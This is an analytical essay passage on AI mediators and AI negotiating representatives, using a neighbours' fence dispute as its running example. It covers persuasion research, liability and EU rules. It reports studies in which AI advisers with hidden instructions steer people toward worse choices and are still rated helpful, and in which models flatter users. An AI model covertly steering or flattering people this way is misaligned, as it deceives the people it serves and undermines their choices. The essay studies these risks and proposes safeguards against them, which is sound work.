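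The defenders' standard is useful, but a mediator could give Ana and Ben equal time, have no stake in the result, let them refuse, and still write any of the four drafts. Ana's right to refuse protects her from getting less than 40 points, but it doesn't help her choose between 60 and 90, especially if she sees only one draft. It protects her even less when her alternative is poor.

A slightly biased mediator is better than a very biased one, so the critics also claim too much if they conclude that neutrality is an illusion. Izumi herself wants mediators to work on reducing their bias. The strength of Fiss's objection depends on what would happen without mediation. It is strong for a tenant who would win $2,000 in court and whose mediator suggests meeting the landlord halfway, but weaker for Ana, who would probably never go to court over a fence. Grillo's objection is strongest when a court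 orders people to mediate, because they are then not entirely free to refuse.

A mediator can therefore aim to be impartial between the two neighbours, but once it proposes terms it can't be neutral between outcomes. It has to use some idea of a good settlement, and the neighbours should know what that idea is.

### How persuasive is AI?

Some influence is legitimate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A mediator that tells Ana how the city usually handles noise complaints is persuading her rather than manipulating her, provided the information is accurate and the mediator would also tell Ben things he doesn't want to hear.

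AI is persuasive in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people persuaded online participants on UK policy. AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, elite debaters by about 8, and professional canvassers by about 7. The debaters could research the issues in advance and earn prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate test, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence.

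The AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Limiting the length of a mediator's messages might therefore be an easy way to protect against undue influence, though Ana might also learn less.

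Covert persuasion on a political issue had much less effect than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

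Velez and colleagues find this reassuring for democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. It is less reassuring for Ana, because she has agreed to discuss the topic on which the mediator might influence her, and it comes up in every message.

In both experiments, an AI with an assigned position talked to one person about public policy, so neither tested a mediator. A mediator has to get two people to accept the same terms, and they can later compare what it told them, which should make steering harder. But it only has to move Ana from one acceptable deal to another, not change a political conviction, and she may have no firm view on how neighbours should divide a fence bill.

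When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But if Ana signs an agreement on the day of the conversation, she may still have to keep to it after the argument has stopped convincing her. The experiment is closer to a different situation, in which Ben's representative messages Ana directly and tries to win her over.

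### Can an AI steer people without trying to?

Some evidence suggests that an AI has to try to steer people in order to do so. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models told to argue for a side persuaded people, while models that only provided information had no detectable effect. However, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI given no instruction to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points by presenting relevant facts and counterarguments, about as much as when it was trying to persuade. These results may be compatible if what matters is whether the AI presents evidence against what someone believes, whatever its instructions are. A mediator that thinks Ana is overestimating her noise complaint would present her with such evidence.

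People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in persuading a machine. If Ana feels the same way, she may leave an AI's slanted summary uncorrected when she would have corrected a human mediator's.

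*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of hidden steering. In the experiment, 233 people made financial or emotional decisions, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend, with help from an AI adviser. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and some of those also had a list of influence tactics.

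The hidden instructions shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). In the emotional decisions, 86.5% of people called the adviser with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral adviser, so user ratings would not reveal a biased mediator. Its bias might be even harder to notice than that of these advisers, because every draft it could choose for Ana and Ben is better than no deal.

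### An AI that takes its user's side

A representative isn't biased for being on Ana's side, since that is its job, but being loyal to her doesn't mean telling her that she is right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter its user excessively. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

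In one of the researchers' experiments, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Half had an AI that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half had one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, the first group ended up about one point surer that they were right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 50% of those with the agreeable AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those with the disapproving one.

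We don't know how much of this difference came from flattery and how much, if any, came from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic, because there was no neutral AI to compare with. Some participants were presumably in the right in their conflicts, and it wouldn't be bad if they apologised less. But in two other experiments, participants imagined themselves in situations where most people would think they were wrong, and the effects on their willingness to make amends were larger.

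People trusted the agreeable AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again, so a company selling AI representatives would have a commercial reason to let them flatter customers. Many people described the agreeable AI as objective or fair. Making the AI's tone warmer or more neutral did not significantly change people's judgments of the conflict, and neither did telling them that the advice came from an AI.

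Flattery on both sides could prevent a deal. The best settlements for Ana and Ben are worth 140 points in total. If their AIs convince each of them to refuse anything below 75, they would need 150, so they would reach no deal and get 40 each. Something similar may explain why lawyers complained to Law360 that clients' chatbots raise their expectations and make cases harder to settle. Cheng and colleagues' AI didn't bargain for anyone, though, and a representative that has seen Ben's offers might be better placed to tell Ana that she is asking for too much.

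A mediator can flatter people too, as Bergen and Kraus's mediator did when it prepared students for an imaginary dispute with roommates. But a mediator also has to deal with the other party, and if it has privately told both Ana and Ben that they are right about the fence, it will have trouble proposing a settlement. Ana's representative can keep agreeing with her until the talks fail, and then blame Ben.

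### Checking for a slant

People can also influence the AI, since Ben can exaggerate to a mediator much as he misreported his points under Adjusted Winner. The safeguards below mainly address the AI's influence on people.

The mediator could disclose its criteria before it hears the details. For example, it could say it will aim for equal scores, or split shared costs evenly unless someone gives a reason not to. Ana and Ben could then choose a rule before they know whom it favours, and check later whether the mediator followed it. A general warning would probably do less. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the AI's effect.

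The mediator could also be instructed to make only accurate statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that this instruction greatly reduced an AI's ability to make people believe conspiracy theories (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). It would stop a mediator from inventing a deadline or exaggerating Ben's determination. But a mediator can still steer people by choosing which true statements to make, and none of the four drafts contains a false statement.

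Offering several drafts makes it easier for the neighbours to see that they have a choice, but it helps only if the drafts cover the whole range. Suppose there are 140 points to divide, and the mediator offers deals that give Ana 60, 65 or 70 and Ben the rest. The middle deal gives Ben 10 points more than Ana, even though it looks like a compromise. A better set of drafts would include the best deal for each neighbour that the other might still accept.

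A swap test checks whether the mediator treats the two people alike. The tester gives it the same dispute twice and exchanges the parties' roles the second time, so that Ben has Ana's priorities, evidence and complaints, and she has his. An impartial mediator should make the same proposal with the names reversed. If it gave Ana 75 points the first time and gives Ben only 65 in her position, something about their identities has affected the result. Researchers test employers for discrimination in a similar way, by sending out matching job applications under different names.

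The tester can also change one thing at a time. Swapping only the names could reveal the kind of bias Izumi suspected, and reversing the order of the two accounts could reveal the effect Cobb and Rifkin described. Naming a large landlord as the other party could show whether the mediator favours a regular customer.

An AI's answers vary from run to run, so a single pair of runs proves little. If its proposals to Ana typically varied by 10 points, the tester would need about 63 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias. Running software that many times is easy, and much easier than comparing hundreds of different disputes. The test works best for a single step, such as writing a proposal from two fixed accounts. In a full conversation, Ana's replies would depend on what the mediator had said, so the tester would have to simulate her.

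The swap test can't detect a preference for certain outcomes or kinds of people. A mediator that always favours the calmer party would pass, because it would favour whichever of Ana and Ben was calmer. A mediator that always tells the poorer party to accept less would also pass. Grillo and Fiss worried about these problems. To find them, the tester would have to vary the parties' anger or wealth and decide how much difference each should make.

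Of these safeguards, only independent advice before signing gives Ana someone who considers her interests alone. An adviser could notice that she had never seen a draft in which Ben paid for the fence. But an AI adviser that flatters her may persuade her to reject a good deal. Ana could guard against this with her own swap test, by describing the dispute without revealing which neighbour she is, or by asking a second time as if she were Ben. If the AI tells her to hold out for more whichever neighbour she claims to be, she should probably ignore that advice.

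## Who is answerable when it goes wrong?

Some bad deals will get past every test and second opinion, and then someone has to fix them or pay for them. An AI can't do this, since it owns nothing and has no licence to lose. The loss has to fall on one of the neighbours, the company that supplied the AI, or a professional who chose to use it.

Two different failures could leave Ana paying for the whole fence that she and Ben are arguing over. In the first, she tells her AI representative that she will never pay for all of it, but it accepts a deal in which she does. In the second, Ben privately tells an AI mediator that he would pay half, but the mediator tells Ana that he refuses to pay anything, and she believes it and signs. Either way she pays $1,200, when an even split would have cost her $600.

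### Is Ana bound by terms she had ruled out?

If Ana's representative were a person, the answer would depend on the agent's authority, which can be actual, based on what the principal has told the agent, or apparent, based on what the principal has led the other side to believe. Ana's agent had no actual authority to accept the whole bill, but if she had told Ben that her agent could settle the matter, without mentioning any limits, he could reasonably rely on the deal and she would probably be bound. She could then claim her loss from the agent. If Ben had known about her limit, she would not be bound unless she later approved the deal.

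US law generally doesn't treat software as an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, confusingly calls some programs "electronic agents". It lets two of them form a contract even if no person knew about the terms.

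Ana may therefore be worse off than with a human agent. If the AI is only her tool, she can't argue that it exceeded its authority, because it had none. Its acceptance is more like a wrong number she typed herself. Courts might still apply the idea of apparent authority to language models, but she can't count on it. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own bad advice about fares, but the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

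Ana's best argument is probably the doctrine of mistake, under which a court may cancel a contract if one side made a serious mistake and the other knew, or had reason to know. This test is hard to apply when no person read the messages. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. It looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software, and held that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. Those programs followed fixed rules, but Ben could not have predicted what his language model would say to Ana's, so a court would learn little from his state of mind when he briefed it. Ana's case would be much stronger if he had told his model to trick hers.

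Ana could avoid most of this by having her representative include one sentence in every message: "No agreement binds Ana until she has approved it herself." Ben could not then reasonably think he had a deal. A fixed limit enforced by ordinary code would also help, since language models sometimes exceed a budget they are given.

### Who can owe her loyalty?

If Ana is bound, she will want her $600 back from someone. A human agent would owe her loyalty and reasonable care, and would have to follow her instructions and tell her what she needed to know. Those duties are useful because she can sue a person who breaks them.

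Consumer Reports' *Designing AI Agents That Work for You, Part 1* applies similar duties to an AI that handles customer-service complaints. Loyalty means acting in the user's interest and with the user's consent, full disclosure means explaining decisions and the use of data, and care means operating safely and reliably. The AI can ask permission before it uses personal information or makes a final decision. If a user wants a refund for airport WiFi that didn't work and the company offers a coupon, the user decides whether to take it. The designers also want the AI's dealings with companies to be traceable and auditable.

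In this design, Consumer Reports acts as the agent, so there is an organisation that could owe the duties. But Ana could enforce the design principles only if a contract or statute made them binding, and software suppliers usually write contracts that limit what they owe when the software fails.

A supplier that also earns money from the other side has a more basic conflict of interest. For example, Ana might pay $10 for her representative while the same supplier earns $50,000 a year from Ben's landlord. Agency law requires an agent with such a conflict to get the principal's informed consent, and a line in terms of service that Ana never reads is a poor substitute.

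The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed that online companies holding people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty and care to their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company might not be able to serve its users loyally when its shareholders profit from exploiting them. The objection is strongest when the company's main income comes from the user's opponents. A duty of loyalty would then require the company to stop serving either the landlord or Ana.

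The supplier could agree never to earn money from both sides of a dispute, though this would be hard for a company whose model is very widely used. Alternatively, a lawyer, a tenants' union or a consumer organisation could be Ana's agent and use the model as a tool. That agent would owe her the duties and could carry insurance. A lawyer would probably charge more than the $600 at stake, but an organisation with thousands of members could spread the cost among them.

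### What a mediator may say

The second failure is a false statement about the other side's position. Ben's own lawyer could have said much the same thing without breaking any professional rule.

Under the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025), a lawyer negotiating for a client may play down the client's willingness to compromise, because people expect this from an opponent and discount it. A lawyer acting as a mediator may not do this, because the parties have no reason to be on their guard. For example, a mediator may not falsely say that an offer is the best the other side will make. A mediator may pass on what a party says, including bluffs, but may not vouch for anything the mediator knows to be false.

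A lawyer-mediator also shouldn't tell Ana that a settlement is in her best interest, because she might think the mediator is acting as her lawyer. An AI that tends to comfort people could break this rule with a single reassuring remark.

The opinion applies only to lawyers, and JAMS's *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation* notes that it is persuasive guidance rather than binding law. The Model Standards of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution cover all mediators. They have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, though a court might use them to judge whether a mediator was careless. Software could follow much of what they require, but someone still has to make certain decisions about the software.

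| Standard | What an AI mediator could do | What needs a responsible person |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Explain the options and let either side leave | Step in when someone seems frightened or confused |
| Impartiality | Apply the same criteria to both sides | Test for bias and take a biased system out of use |
| Conflicts of interest | Show both parties a disclosure | Find out who pays the supplier and refuse a case if necessary |
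| Competence | Handle disputes of a kind it has handled well before | Decide which disputes those are and report results honestly |
| Confidentiality | Keep one party's secrets out of messages to the other | Control who can read the records or train models on them |

Two further rules affect how companies could train and charge for AI mediators. A mediator must not undermine the parties' self-determination to get a higher settlement rate, so a company that trained its model only to maximise settlements would risk breaking this rule. A mediator also should not charge a fee that depends on the result, which would rule out charging per settlement.

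The standards are less helpful when a language model garbles Ben's offer. Like the American Bar Association's opinion, they forbid a mediator from knowingly misrepresenting a fact. If no person read the message, nobody knowingly misled Ana. She would have to complain about competence instead, and show that whoever offered the service should have tested it better or checked its messages.

### How confidentiality can hide the mistake

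Suppose Ben mentions to Ana over the fence that he had offered to pay half. To prove what went wrong, Ana needs records of what Ben told the mediator and what the mediator told her. Mediation law may prevent her from using them.

Confidentiality is useful because it helps people negotiate openly. Ben might never have offered half if Ana could quote him in court after the talks failed. Under the Model Standards, a mediator may not pass on anything from a private session without the consent of the person who disclosed it. State laws also restrict the use of mediation conversations as evidence. JAMS, a private provider of mediation and arbitration, defends California's nearly absolute protection on the grounds that it allows people to be candid.

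The same protection can shield bad work. In *Cassel v. Superior Court* (2011), a client said his lawyers had pressed him during a mediation to settle for $1.25 million, although they had agreed beforehand that he would take no less than $2 million. California's Supreme Court held that he could not use their private conversations about the mediation as evidence in his malpractice suit. The case resembles the first failure, except that the representatives were human.

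About a dozen states have adopted the Uniform Mediation Act, which generally keeps what people say in mediation from being used as evidence. It makes exceptions for malpractice claims against a mediator and, in some circumstances, for attempts to cancel a settlement. The act defines a mediator as an individual, so it might not cover a fully automated mediation. Ana could then use the messages as evidence more easily, but so could someone who later sued her.

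Some mediators are also immune from lawsuits. In *Wagshal v. Foster* (1994), a US appeals court gave court-appointed mediators the same kind of immunity as judges, partly because people might not do the work if disappointed parties could sue them. This argument is weaker for a software company, which can buy insurance and spread the cost over many cases. But if every dispute over a $1,200 fence could lead to a lawsuit, companies might not offer cheap mediation. A guarantee to cover losses up to the amount in dispute might be a reasonable compromise.

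An AI mediator can also keep exact transcripts of its private talks with each side, which human mediators rarely do. The law could allow an independent reviewer to read them and report only whether the mediator had described each side's position accurately. Ana would get an answer without learning anything else Ben had said.

### An overseer who can see everything

Some companies already offer AI mediation. *Meet Adri*, from Mediation Magazine's MedAItion series, describes an AI mediator from the startup Dyspute.ai. Adri interviews each party privately, then immediately proposes a settlement, which is not binding. The parties vote on it, and each sees the other's vote but not the other's private feedback. They can then make counteroffers or vote on revised proposals.

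Dyspute.ai tested its first version in March 2025 with no human involved. Testers said they would feel more comfortable with a human somewhere in the process, so the company rebuilt the service and relaunched it in January 2026. It now sells the service to mediators and mediation organisations, which decide in each case whether to step in. The founder, Renee Jackson, told LawSites that some providers can't find enough human mediators to offer mediation at affordable prices (*Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform*, 2026).

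The human overseer can read both private interviews, the private feedback, the votes and the documents, and could find the mistake in minutes if Ana complained. Finding it without a complaint would be much harder. Jackson imagines overseers with hundreds of cases, who step in only when a case stalls. But a false statement that persuades Ana to sign produces a quick settlement, which looks like a success. Reading the exchanges in 300 cases at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours.

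Jackson says that Adri avoids inventing facts because its instructions limit it to the case file. This should make it less likely to introduce facts from outside the dispute, but a model can still misreport what is in the file, including Ben's offer. Dyspute.ai's pilot programmes were only beginning to produce data when Jackson spoke to the magazine, so it is too early to say how often this happens.

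The overseer's access also takes away some of the parties' privacy. Ana and Ben should know before they start that a person may read what they tell the AI in private, and should have to agree to it.

Most professional guidance covers human mediators who use AI as a tool, rather than AI that acts as a mediator or representative. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026), from the UK, tells mediators to check AI outputs manually, get clients' consent and consider whether a tool could make them appear partial. The Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* adds that parties should be able to opt out of mediation if the technology makes them uncomfortable. The Singapore Mediation Centre's *SMC Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) offers a sample statement in which the mediator promises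 to assess the AI's outputs independently.

Guidelines from several countries largely agree on human supervision, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*. The piece, written by a member of a Brazilian committee drafting such guidelines, argues that the human in the loop in mediation should be the mediator rather than a separate reviewer. Adri's overseers don't meet that standard when they leave a case alone. Requiring a human mediator would make clear whom Ana could blame, but would remove most of the savings that make mediation affordable for a dispute over a fence.

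### What European law covers

The European Union is turning some of these principles into law.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, transparency | AI that deals directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | AI that helps decide disputes with legally binding outcomes | 2 December 2027 |
| Revised directive on consumer disputes | Automated help with decisions in disputes between consumers and traders | 20 September 2028 |

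EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began enforcing the transparency rules in August. Suppliers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The experimental mediator whose designers told it not to mention being an AI unless asked would probably break this rule if a company offered it in the EU.

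The high-risk duties are much heavier and include risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight. They apply to AI that helps judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and to AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to interpret these categories.

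Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the draft, AI in this field is high-risk only if the outcome of the process has legal effects under national law. Arbitration usually qualifies because an award is enforceable, while mediation typically doesn't because its outcome doesn't bind the parties by itself. AI that the parties or their lawyers use is outside the high-risk category.

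Under the draft, neither of Ana's two AIs would normally count as high-risk. This is reasonable for her representative, which doesn't decide anything for Ben, but less convincing for the mediator. A settlement usually becomes a binding contract once both sides sign, and Ana's freedom to refuse it didn't help her when she had false information about the alternatives. If the mediator had also predicted how a court would rule, it would have done much the same legal analysis as an arbitrator's assistant.

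The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its summary of the draft that adding a human doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, so an AI that drafts arbitration awards for a human to approve could still be covered. Suppliers of general-purpose models and agent platforms would also have to either exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts or accept the duties for high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

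Even in arbitration, people disagree about who should be responsible. The draft counts arbitration institutions among the bodies that resolve disputes, although they usually administer cases and leave the decision to arbitrators. In a joint letter in July, the SCC Arbitration Institute (2026) and other institutions asked the Commission to classify AI as high-risk when arbitrators, or others acting for them, use it to reach a decision.

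The December 2027 date comes from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Private systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly. A company could release an AI arbitrator a month before the deadline and avoid those duties for some time.

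The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) comes closer to giving someone in Ana's position a remedy. A body that uses automated means in deciding consumer disputes will have to tell both sides in advance and let them request a review of the outcome by a qualified person. The directive covers bodies that propose a solution as well as those that impose one. It applies only to disputes between consumers and traders, so Ana could use it against the company that sold her the fence but not against Ben.

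### Putting the deal right

The two arrangements leave Ana with different evidence and different ways out.

| | Two representatives | One mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Ana can keep her briefing and every offer | Only the mediator's operator has both private talks |
| Reasons | Her agent can explain why it accepted, perhaps inaccurately | The mediator can explain a draft, but not by revealing secrets |
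| Right to refuse | Only if she kept it | Until she signs |
| Undoing the deal | Easier if Ben's side knew about the mistake | Harder if Ben innocently relied on the deal |

Ana can easily prove that her representative failed by showing that the terms it accepted conflict with her instructions. It is harder for her to get out of the deal or find someone to compensate her. If the mediator fails, she will have trouble even noticing, because she never saw what Ben had offered.

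Cancelling the mediated settlement could also be unfair to Ben. Under American contract law, Ana may be able to cancel because of a third party's false statement, but generally not if Ben was unaware of it and has already relied on the deal. If he has spent $900 on soundproofing because of their agreement, she may have to pay for the fence and seek compensation from the mediator's operator.

It would be better to catch the mistake before anyone signs. A mediator already needs Ben's consent to pass on what he says in private, so it could show him the exact sentence it plans to send to Ana. He would probably correct an error that hurt him, but he might leave one that helped him, such as the claim that he would pay nothing. The mediator's records would at least show that he had approved the sentence, so he could no longer be considered an innocent party.

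Ana's right to approve her representative's deals has a similar weakness, because it protects her only if she reads them. Few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents, and people who receive many requests for approval may start to accept them without looking. A cooling-off period of, say, three days would give her another chance under either arrangement. She might notice that she was paying for the whole fence, or talk to Ben and discover what he had really offered. But Ben could also change his mind during that period, and neither of them could safely order the fence until it ended.
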